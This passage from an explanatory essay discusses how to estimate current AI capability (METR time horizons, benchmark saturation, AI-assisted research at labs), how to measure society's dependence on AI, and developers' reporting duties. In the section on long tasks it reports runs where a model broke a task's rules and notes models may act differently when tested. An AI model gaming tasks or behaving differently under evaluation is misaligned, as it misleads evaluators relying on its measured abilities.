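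Memon and colleagues therefore let the observation equation depend on earlier policy, and argue that models should explicitly represent the incentives behind a report. But analysts can rarely tell from reports alone how much those incentives distort them. To estimate the distortion, they need some observations that the people reporting can't influence, such as audits of randomly chosen banks.

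## What would it take to estimate current AI capability?

"Current AI capability" can mean what the best released model can do or what the best model inside a developer can do, and the internal model may be months ahead. Either model might be capable of more than anyone has yet seen, because results depend on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's abilities.

"Current AI capability" can refer to several hidden states, and people need different ones for different decisions. A company choosing a coding tool wants to know what released models do with ordinary prompting. A government worried about misuse wants to know what a determined user could get from the same models with a lot of effort. Anyone worried that AI is speeding up its own development needs to know about models that only their developers can use.

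### Measuring a model by the length of its tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that people have also attempted and measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

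By early 2026, METR was using about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anything from a second to more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. As METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its own method, the curve is logistic, which amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^β

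Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β works out to about 0.6. The predicted success rate is therefore 82% for a one-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is only 70 minutes for this model.

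The horizons below are from METR's data file as of October 2026, as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column is the date METR first added each model to its page.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Added by METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 19 December |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 4 February |
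| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 20 February |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes | 15 April |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes | 10 April |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours | 8 May |

In METR's current fit, which covers models since 2023, the horizon doubles about every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. The growth rate is much better known than any one model's horizon, partly because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate.

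The intervals for single models are wide mainly because there are few long tasks. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can look up, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and better results can sometimes lower it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the actual results, a few surprising failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

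### How far behind are the published figures?

Developers finish training a model before they release it, but they seldom publish the date training ended. According to METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had access to the model four weeks before its release, so the gap between the end of training and release was at least four weeks.

METR's review of mid-February to mid-March 2026, as summarised by Metavert, gives a longer estimate. The best public model had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR judged that companies' best internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. The 50% figures are a poor guide to the gap between public and internal models because METR's tasks can't measure much beyond 16 hours. The 80% figures are within the measurable range, and going from 1.5 hours to 3 or 4 takes 1 to 1.4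 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, that is four to six months of progress.

The published figures caught up sooner than that. On 8 May, METR published horizons of 17.4 and 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview, close to what it had judged that companies had internally two or three months earlier. A single release can close a gap that ordinary progress would take much longer to close, so the size of a capability lead is an imprecise guide to how many days the public figures will lag.

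Evaluation adds its own delay, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to set up a model, run the tasks and check the results. The delay in the table was less than three weeks for Opus 4.6 but more than six for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models never get a figure, which is incomplete ascertainment rather than delay. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its page as recent models without a figure, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The data file that Metavert read in October still had nothing newer than the April model.

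The time between a model's release and the discovery of better ways to use it is the hardest delay to measure. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* cites UK AI Security Institute tests from June 2026 in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, where scores changed with the number of attempts and the amount of text each model could generate. So some of what a model can do may stay hidden until someone allows it more attempts or more text. METR (2026) also raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% in January 2026, several months after the model's release, but it had changed both its tasks and its testing software, so better ways of using the model may explain little of the rise. To measure this delay properly, a tester would have to retest the same model on the same tasks with each year's new tools.

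The growth rate allows a crude nowcast of the best released model, using only the prediction step of a filter. If the Mythos figure was right for April and the trend continued, the 50% horizon in early December 2026 would be about 64 hours (17.4 × 2^(243/129)). The low end of the Mythos interval and the slowest doubling (158 days) give about 25 hours, while the high end and the fastest doubling (104 days) give about 280 hours.

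Even that range assumes the trend held. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, and the forecaster concluded that the guess had been too low.

### When a test runs out of hard questions

METR warns that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people that long, so a model that can do nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning they know only that the true value lies beyond some limit.

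Suppose five models come out four months apart with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the test stops at 16. The published results are 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. The analyst should record the last three as "16 or more", because taking them at face value would make progress seem to stop, and dropping them would hide the fact that the later models did well. In the update step of a filter, the analyst then uses the probability that the horizon is at least 16 hours, not exactly 16. This rules out a drop below 16 hours, but distinguishing continued doubling from much slower or faster growth would require harder tasks.

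Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, become uninformative well before anyone scores 100%. If scores follow a logistic curve as capability grows, going from 98% to 99% takes about the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer. On a test of 200 questions, however, the gain from 98% to 99% is only 2 more right answers, compared with about 33 for the gain from 50% to 67%. Chance alone moves a score near 98% by about 1 percentage point (one standard deviation), so those 2 extra answers are barely distinguishable from luck. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score only about 98%.

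Longer tasks don't solve every measurement problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model broke a task's rules were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. The interval around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

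*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's 20 November update on public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful.

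### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research group, gets round saturation by combining 41 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. As easy tests stop distinguishing between models, harder ones take over. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a logistic curve relating a model's capability C to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. We can put benchmarks on a common scale by using models that have taken more than one. Suppose an easy benchmark has D = 0 and a = 1, and model B scores 90% on it, so B's capability is 2.2. If B scores 50% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2.2. Model C has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 90%. If that benchmark's curve is equally steep, C's capability is 4.4, and we can compare C with models that have taken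 only the easy benchmark.

The frontier rose about 8 points a year on this index before 2024 and about 15.5 points a year by May 2026, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. The site had not checked these numbers against Epoch's own page.

### Does capability have a unit?

An objection to all of this is that capability, unlike a number of infections, has no natural unit. Suppose an index is 10, 20 and 30 in successive years. If Epoch squared every value, it would be 100, 400 and 900. Epoch could adjust each benchmark's curve to match, and the new index would rank every model in the same order and predict exactly the same scores. But progress that was steady on the original scale would accelerate on the new one, so the doubling of the index's yearly rise depends partly on Epoch's choice of scale.

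Hours of human work measure how difficult a task is for people, which can differ from how difficult it is for AI. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects time horizons, the length of tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. A single number may therefore average abilities that are only weakly related.

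The best reply is to estimate something more concrete, such as the share of a fixed list of tasks that a model can finish at a stated cost and reliability. That quantity has a unit, and rescaling an index doesn't change it. Epoch AI acknowledges that an index value on its own is abstract, so it does something similar by converting values back into expected scores. GDP has a related problem, since it adds haircuts to steel, but economists still find it useful because they agree to use prices as weights.

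I think this is a good enough answer for an official who cares about particular tasks.

The claim that AI progress in general has sped up still depends on which tasks are included and how much weight each one gets.

Developers can also use pretraining loss, which requires no tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a developer can calculate it long before release. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Loss is therefore like the amount of virus in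 sewage, which is available early but has an unstable relationship to the hidden state. For loss, that relationship shifts whenever developers change how much they rely on reinforcement learning.

### A reporting triangle for AI models

The correction for late case reports might also work for late discoveries about models. The invented figures below give the longest time horizon, in hours, that anyone had demonstrated with the best model released in each month, as of the end of March.

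| Month of release | Known that month | One month later | Two months later | Estimated final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| February | 10 | 15 | – | 20 |
| March | 12 | – | – | 24 |

The latest known figures for January, February and March are 16, 15 and 12 hours, which makes models appear to be getting worse. The chain ladder corrects this. The combined figure for January and February grew from 18 to 27 hours in the first month after release, a factor of 1.5. January's figure then grew from 12 to 16 hours, a factor of 1.33. March's estimate is 12 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 24 hours, and the corrected figures of 16, 20 and 24 rise by 4 hours a month.

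The correction would be much less reliable for real models than for cases. A factor in a case triangle summarises hundreds of reports, but a factor for models may depend on one team finding one good technique. If January's last figure had been 14, March's estimate would drop to 21. METR added only about 20 models to its page between March 2025 and May 2026, and most were not the best model of their month.

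Evaluation delays also tend to grow as models improve, because testers are more likely to have to build harder tasks or review more suspicious runs. An analyst who kept using the old factors would then underestimate the newest models, just as the German nowcasts were too low when Saxony's hospitals fell behind.

There is also never a final count for AI capability. Someone may find a better use for a model years after its release, or everyone may stop testing it once a successor appears. Published figures can later go down. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then cut this to 12 after correcting a statistical mistake. Its new task suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

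In place of a final count, testers could use a target fixed in advance, such as a model's best result within six months of release on an unchanged set of tasks. They would need to save every dated version of the results and keep testing models after interest in them had faded. After a few years, they could compare old nowcasts with the six-month results and base their uncertainty intervals on the errors. This would not help with internal models, which have no row in the reporting triangle until their developers release them or let someone test them.

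### What six months can hide

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An outsider still relying on the February figure in August would have underestimated the share by a factor of at least 26. Over the same six months, a time horizon that doubled every 129 days would have grown only 2.6-fold.

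Extrapolating would not have been a safe way to fill the gap either, because the share must have doubled at least once every 39 days or so, and two more doublings would take it past 100%.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures, so rating errors could look like progress. If the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of human-led work, February's share would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. February's actual share was so low that a constant error of this kind must have been below 1%, which is too small to explain the rise. But the error may not have been constant, especially if a newer model did the later ratings or if people and Claude had begun to share work in ways that are harder to classify. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of work from each month.

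Other figures from Anthropic moved much less. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

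Claude could do a large share of the work without making research much faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. For a bigger gain, Claude would also have to speed up the work that people lead.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic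 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on a new model, reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

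Both companies could be right about themselves, since they may use AI differently. They also used different scales, and progress can be steady on one scale but accelerating on another. Google's account also soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

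## How could society's dependence on AI be measured?

Suppose every clerk in an insurance office uses a chatbot to draft letters, while a model few of them know about checks outgoing payments for fraud. If the chatbot failed, the clerks could switch to a rival product or write the letters themselves, but if the fraud model failed, the office might have to stop paying claims for weeks. Almost any measure of use would rank the chatbot above the fraud model, even though the office may depend more on the fraud model.

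Adoption means whether a person or firm uses AI at all, and intensity means how much they use it. Dependence is the loss that would remain after people had adapted to being without AI. Regular statistics cover adoption fairly well and intensity patchily, but hardly any cover dependence.

### Counting firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share among firms with 250 or more employees was about 41% by early October.

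Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover AI used in "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change but quotes a Census economist who thought the bureau was discarding its record of growth since 2023.

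A statistical agency can keep such a record by asking half the firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. With 10,000 answers to each version, the sampling error on a seven-point gap would be about one point. But one correction factor would not suit every industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the new wording raised the rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

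The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The last survey before the change gave 24.6%, and the next two gave 24.2% and 25.0%. The rate had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so the new results were 0.7 and 0.2 points below trend. Results ordinarily vary by about that much between surveys, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

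Even the broader question probably misses much of firms' AI use. A firm may not think of its transcription software as AI until it sees speech recognition on a list. European statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies, and five times as many firms report using AI for any purpose as for production. Applying that ratio to the US rate of AI use for production in early 2025 gives 34%, twice what the bureau found when it broadened its question later that year.

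### Six answers for one country

These are recent US figures from firms, workers and payment records:

| What the figure covers | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI (Census) | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 |
| Firms that used AI, weighted by employment (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workforce employed at firms using AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
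| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Published October 2026 |
| Firms in Ramp's payment data that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |

Much of the spread in survey estimates of AI use comes from what each survey counts. For example, an economy might have ten firms, nine with 5 employees each and one with 455. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of employees work at a firm that has, and 36% of employees use it.

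Allen thinks such differences are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. They can't be the only reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses a special Census supplement, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census's 18% and the executives' 78%. Allen suggests that executives may know more about what their firms do, or may feel pressure to report using AI. Firms may also take the Census question to mean substantial use.

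### Asking workers

The 40.5% comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a quarterly survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The figure is surprising because *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives a rate of 45.2% for the second quarter. Recent waves have included about 3,500 employed people each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly five points, which is about four times the standard error for a simple random sample. But the survey recruits from an online panel, and the mix of people who answer can change in ways that weighting doesn't correct. The Census rate also rose over the same months, so I would wait for another wave before concluding that fewer workers are using AI.

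*Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly in a study involving the pollster Gallup. That is lower than the Bick survey's figure for the second quarter of 2026, when 39.2% had used generative AI for work in the previous week.

Intensity of use is much lower than adoption. Workers used generative AI during 6.3% of their working hours that quarter, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but no task has a usage rate above 70%.

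One question in the survey comes close to measuring dependence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) explains that people who used generative AI in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Their answers added up to 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter and 2.1% in August. At the second-quarter rate, work that now takes 100 hours would take about 102 without AI.

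That could be far too low as an estimate of dependence. It assumes people can still do the work by hand and can find the extra hours. Non-users count as zero, even if they rely on a colleague or supplier who uses AI. People may also misjudge the time they save. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

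### Logs and payments

AI companies can see what people type, so they don't need to rely on users' memory. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work task they resemble, and OpenAI economists did something similar for ChatGPT in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that no two of the four sources correlated above 0.4 across tasks.

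One problem is that the software usually classifies chats without information about the user's job. It put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. It would probably put a lawyer's chat about polishing a contract there too, although the lawyer's task is drafting legal documents.

Logs are better for studying how a known group works. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. They also found that the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. But logs from one company leave out non-users and people who use a rival's product, and they can't show what the scientists would have done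 without ChatGPT.

Payment records avoid faulty memory and vague definitions. Ramp, which provides company cards, counts a firm as an adopter if it pays for any AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the share was 55.9% in September, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms. Payment records also miss free use. Only 4.5% of US consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026), while 60.8% of working-age adults use generative AI, according to the Harvard tracker.

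AI spending is also extremely concentrated. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026, more than 600 times as much as the typical firm (PYMNTS, *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*, 2026). The typical firm therefore spent about $12 or less per employee. Total AI spending grew by 1.65% in October (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026), but total spending can rise or fall with prices while use stays the same.

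Using Ramp's data, Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business use of AI drops sharply at weekends, as other company spending does, and inferred that people still direct most of that use. The inference is reasonable, but an AI system that processed invoices with no human involvement would also do less work on Sundays if few invoices arrived.

### Use, effect and dependence

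Heavy use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If people still have to review and test everything before release, the extra code can accumulate unreleased.

Executives report even smaller effects. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of firms in the Census supplement reported no change in employment due to AI over six months.

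These firms could still be worse off if they lost AI. The effect of AI is the difference between a firm today and the same firm if it had never adopted AI, whereas dependence compares the firm today with what it would be after losing AI. These can differ because the firm may have changed since adopting AI. For example, if a firm lets its translators go and produces the same number of translations with AI, its output hasn't changed, but it could produce hardly any without AI.

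### When people lost access

The most direct evidence comes from cases where people suddenly had to manage without AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. The company blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians used tools for getting round internet blocks much more.

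The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and reported quite different results. Less experienced programmers wrote more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The main result of the first paper therefore deserves little weight. The ban was also a weak test of dependence because ChatGPT was only four months old, other AI coding tools still worked, and anyone with a virtual private network could evade the block.

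Service outages provide more cases, and users can't predict them. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news. But an investor who waits three hours for the service to return may lose almost nothing. Outages may also be more likely when demand is unusually high, which could distort the comparison.

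### Disruption or lost skill?

A short AI outage mostly measures disruption, which fades as people find substitutes. But people can't regain lost skills by switching suppliers.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) analyzed only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the 19 highly experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

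The study was observational, so something else may have changed. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may miss more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although AI usually raises detection in trials, so I suspect the patients or the workload had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have been paying less attention, and their attention could recover within days if the AI were permanently removed.

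A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish school students a standard chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than others in practice, but 17% worse in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The students had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one, and such failures may matter more for dependence in the long run, as people who learned their jobs before AI retire.

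To separate disruption from lost skill, a researcher would need to measure how well people did the work before they had AI, how well they do it on the first day without it, and how well they do it after some weeks of practice. Provided the work hasn't become harder, the gap between the first and last measurements is a better measure of lost skill than the gap on the first day.

### Designing a stress test

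A stress test of dependence would put a hypothetical shock to an organisation, as a bank test does, but the shock would be the loss of an AI service. The tester has to specify which service fails, for how long, and which substitutes people may use. The result is then

loss = sum over days of (normal output − output without the service) + extra costs of coping

Two hypothetical insurers each settle 100 claims a day, 60 by AI and 40 by staff. Firm A has signed a contract with a second AI supplier and kept its staff in practice at settling simple claims by hand. Firm B has done neither. The AI supplier that both firms use then fails for ten working days.

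| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims AI settles on a normal day | 60 | 60 |
| Claims settled per day, days 1–2 | 70 | 40 |
| Claims settled per day, days 3–5 | 95 | 40 |
| Claims settled per day, days 6–10 | 95 | 50 |
| Shortfall over ten days | 100 | 550 |

The firms would give the same answers to the Census Bureau and have the same usage logs, but firm B loses five and a half times as much. Spending data might even make firm A look more dependent, because it pays two suppliers.

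The result depends on the scenario. If the outage lasted one day, firm A would fall short by 30 claims and firm B by 60, so firm B would look only twice as dependent. If it lasted a year, firm B would have time to sign up another supplier and retrain its staff, and the two firms might lose similar amounts per day. If firm A's second supplier ran on the same model as the first, firm A would stay at 70 claims a day and fall short by 300.

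Having a few randomly chosen teams work without AI for a week would give better estimates of these numbers than asking managers to guess them. Asking would cost less, but managers may never have tried working without the service. The teams should get little warning, because managers who know the date can postpone difficult work or bring in extra staff. In a hospital, where a real withdrawal could harm patients, doctors could read old scans without AI instead. Even a well-run trial will understate the loss from a general failure, because colleagues who still have AI can help the teams that don't.

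### Precedents in banking

Bank regulators already require broadly similar tests. Under UK operational-resilience rules that took effect in March 2022, banks must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. By March 2025, banks had to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

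In 2024, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks against a hypothetical cyberattack that disabled the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out an actual recovery. The test examined how they would respond and recover, rather than how much capital they would have left. It is probably the closest model for a test of AI dependence, but it assumes that a bank can restore its own systems. A bank whose AI supplier has gone out of business needs a substitute. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to plan their exit from suppliers that support critical functions.

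Regulators have also started to look at suppliers that many banks share. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, but they rated only 16% of their uses as highly important to the business. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022.

Adding up the results of separate tests can understate the total shortfall when firms share suppliers. Suppose a thousand insurers like firm A all name the same backup, and each passes its own test with a shortfall of 100 claims, or 100,000 in total. If the backup can serve only 200 of them when the main supplier fails, the other 800 each fall short by 300 claims, and the total rises to 260,000.

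## Who would have to report what about AI, and to whom?

Supervisors can find out that hundreds of firms rely on one AI supplier only if those firms have to tell them. Many methods for estimating a hidden present state depend on a legal duty to report. In England, a doctor who suspects a notifiable disease must tell the local authority within three days, without waiting for a laboratory to confirm it. US banks file a standard return every quarter, and regulators publish most of it. Examiners also inspect unpublished records, and a banker who falsifies records to deceive them can be imprisoned for up to 30 years.

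AI developers now have duties that resemble these, but most apply only when a company releases a model.

### What developers have to disclose

California's law SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

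Under the law, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and concern risk rather than capability, so a developer could truthfully report that the risk is low because few employees have access, without giving any figure for what the model can do.

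New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. That office can add reporting requirements, so it might be able to demand regular capability figures without a new law. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The items Wiley lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses and owners, though the requirement to have one resembles a licence. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

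The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations in training. That can be months before release, but the notice covers the size of the training run, not the model's abilities. Most of the Act's other duties apply to models on the EU market, and it exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. But the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power that SB 53 doesn't give California.

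The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" when six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord recommends that companies track their models' capabilities in sensitive areas such as biology, hire an outside auditor to check that their controls work, and have an independent board committee review the auditor's reports (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

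The companies have since agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each should have an internal safety team, an auditor and a published roadmap for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

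The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers simply to "models". That could include internal models, but it's unclear whether auditors must see them.

| Regime | What someone must learn about internal models | When | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | That training will pass a size threshold | Within two weeks | European Commission |
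| California | Summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| White House accord | Possibly the auditor's findings | No date | The company's own board committee |

Bank returns are useful because every bank fills in the same lines using the same definitions. California's legislature called for "standardized" reporting in the preamble to SB 53. But the law lets each developer choose its own tests and risk thresholds, so two companies could both report a low risk after measuring quite different things.

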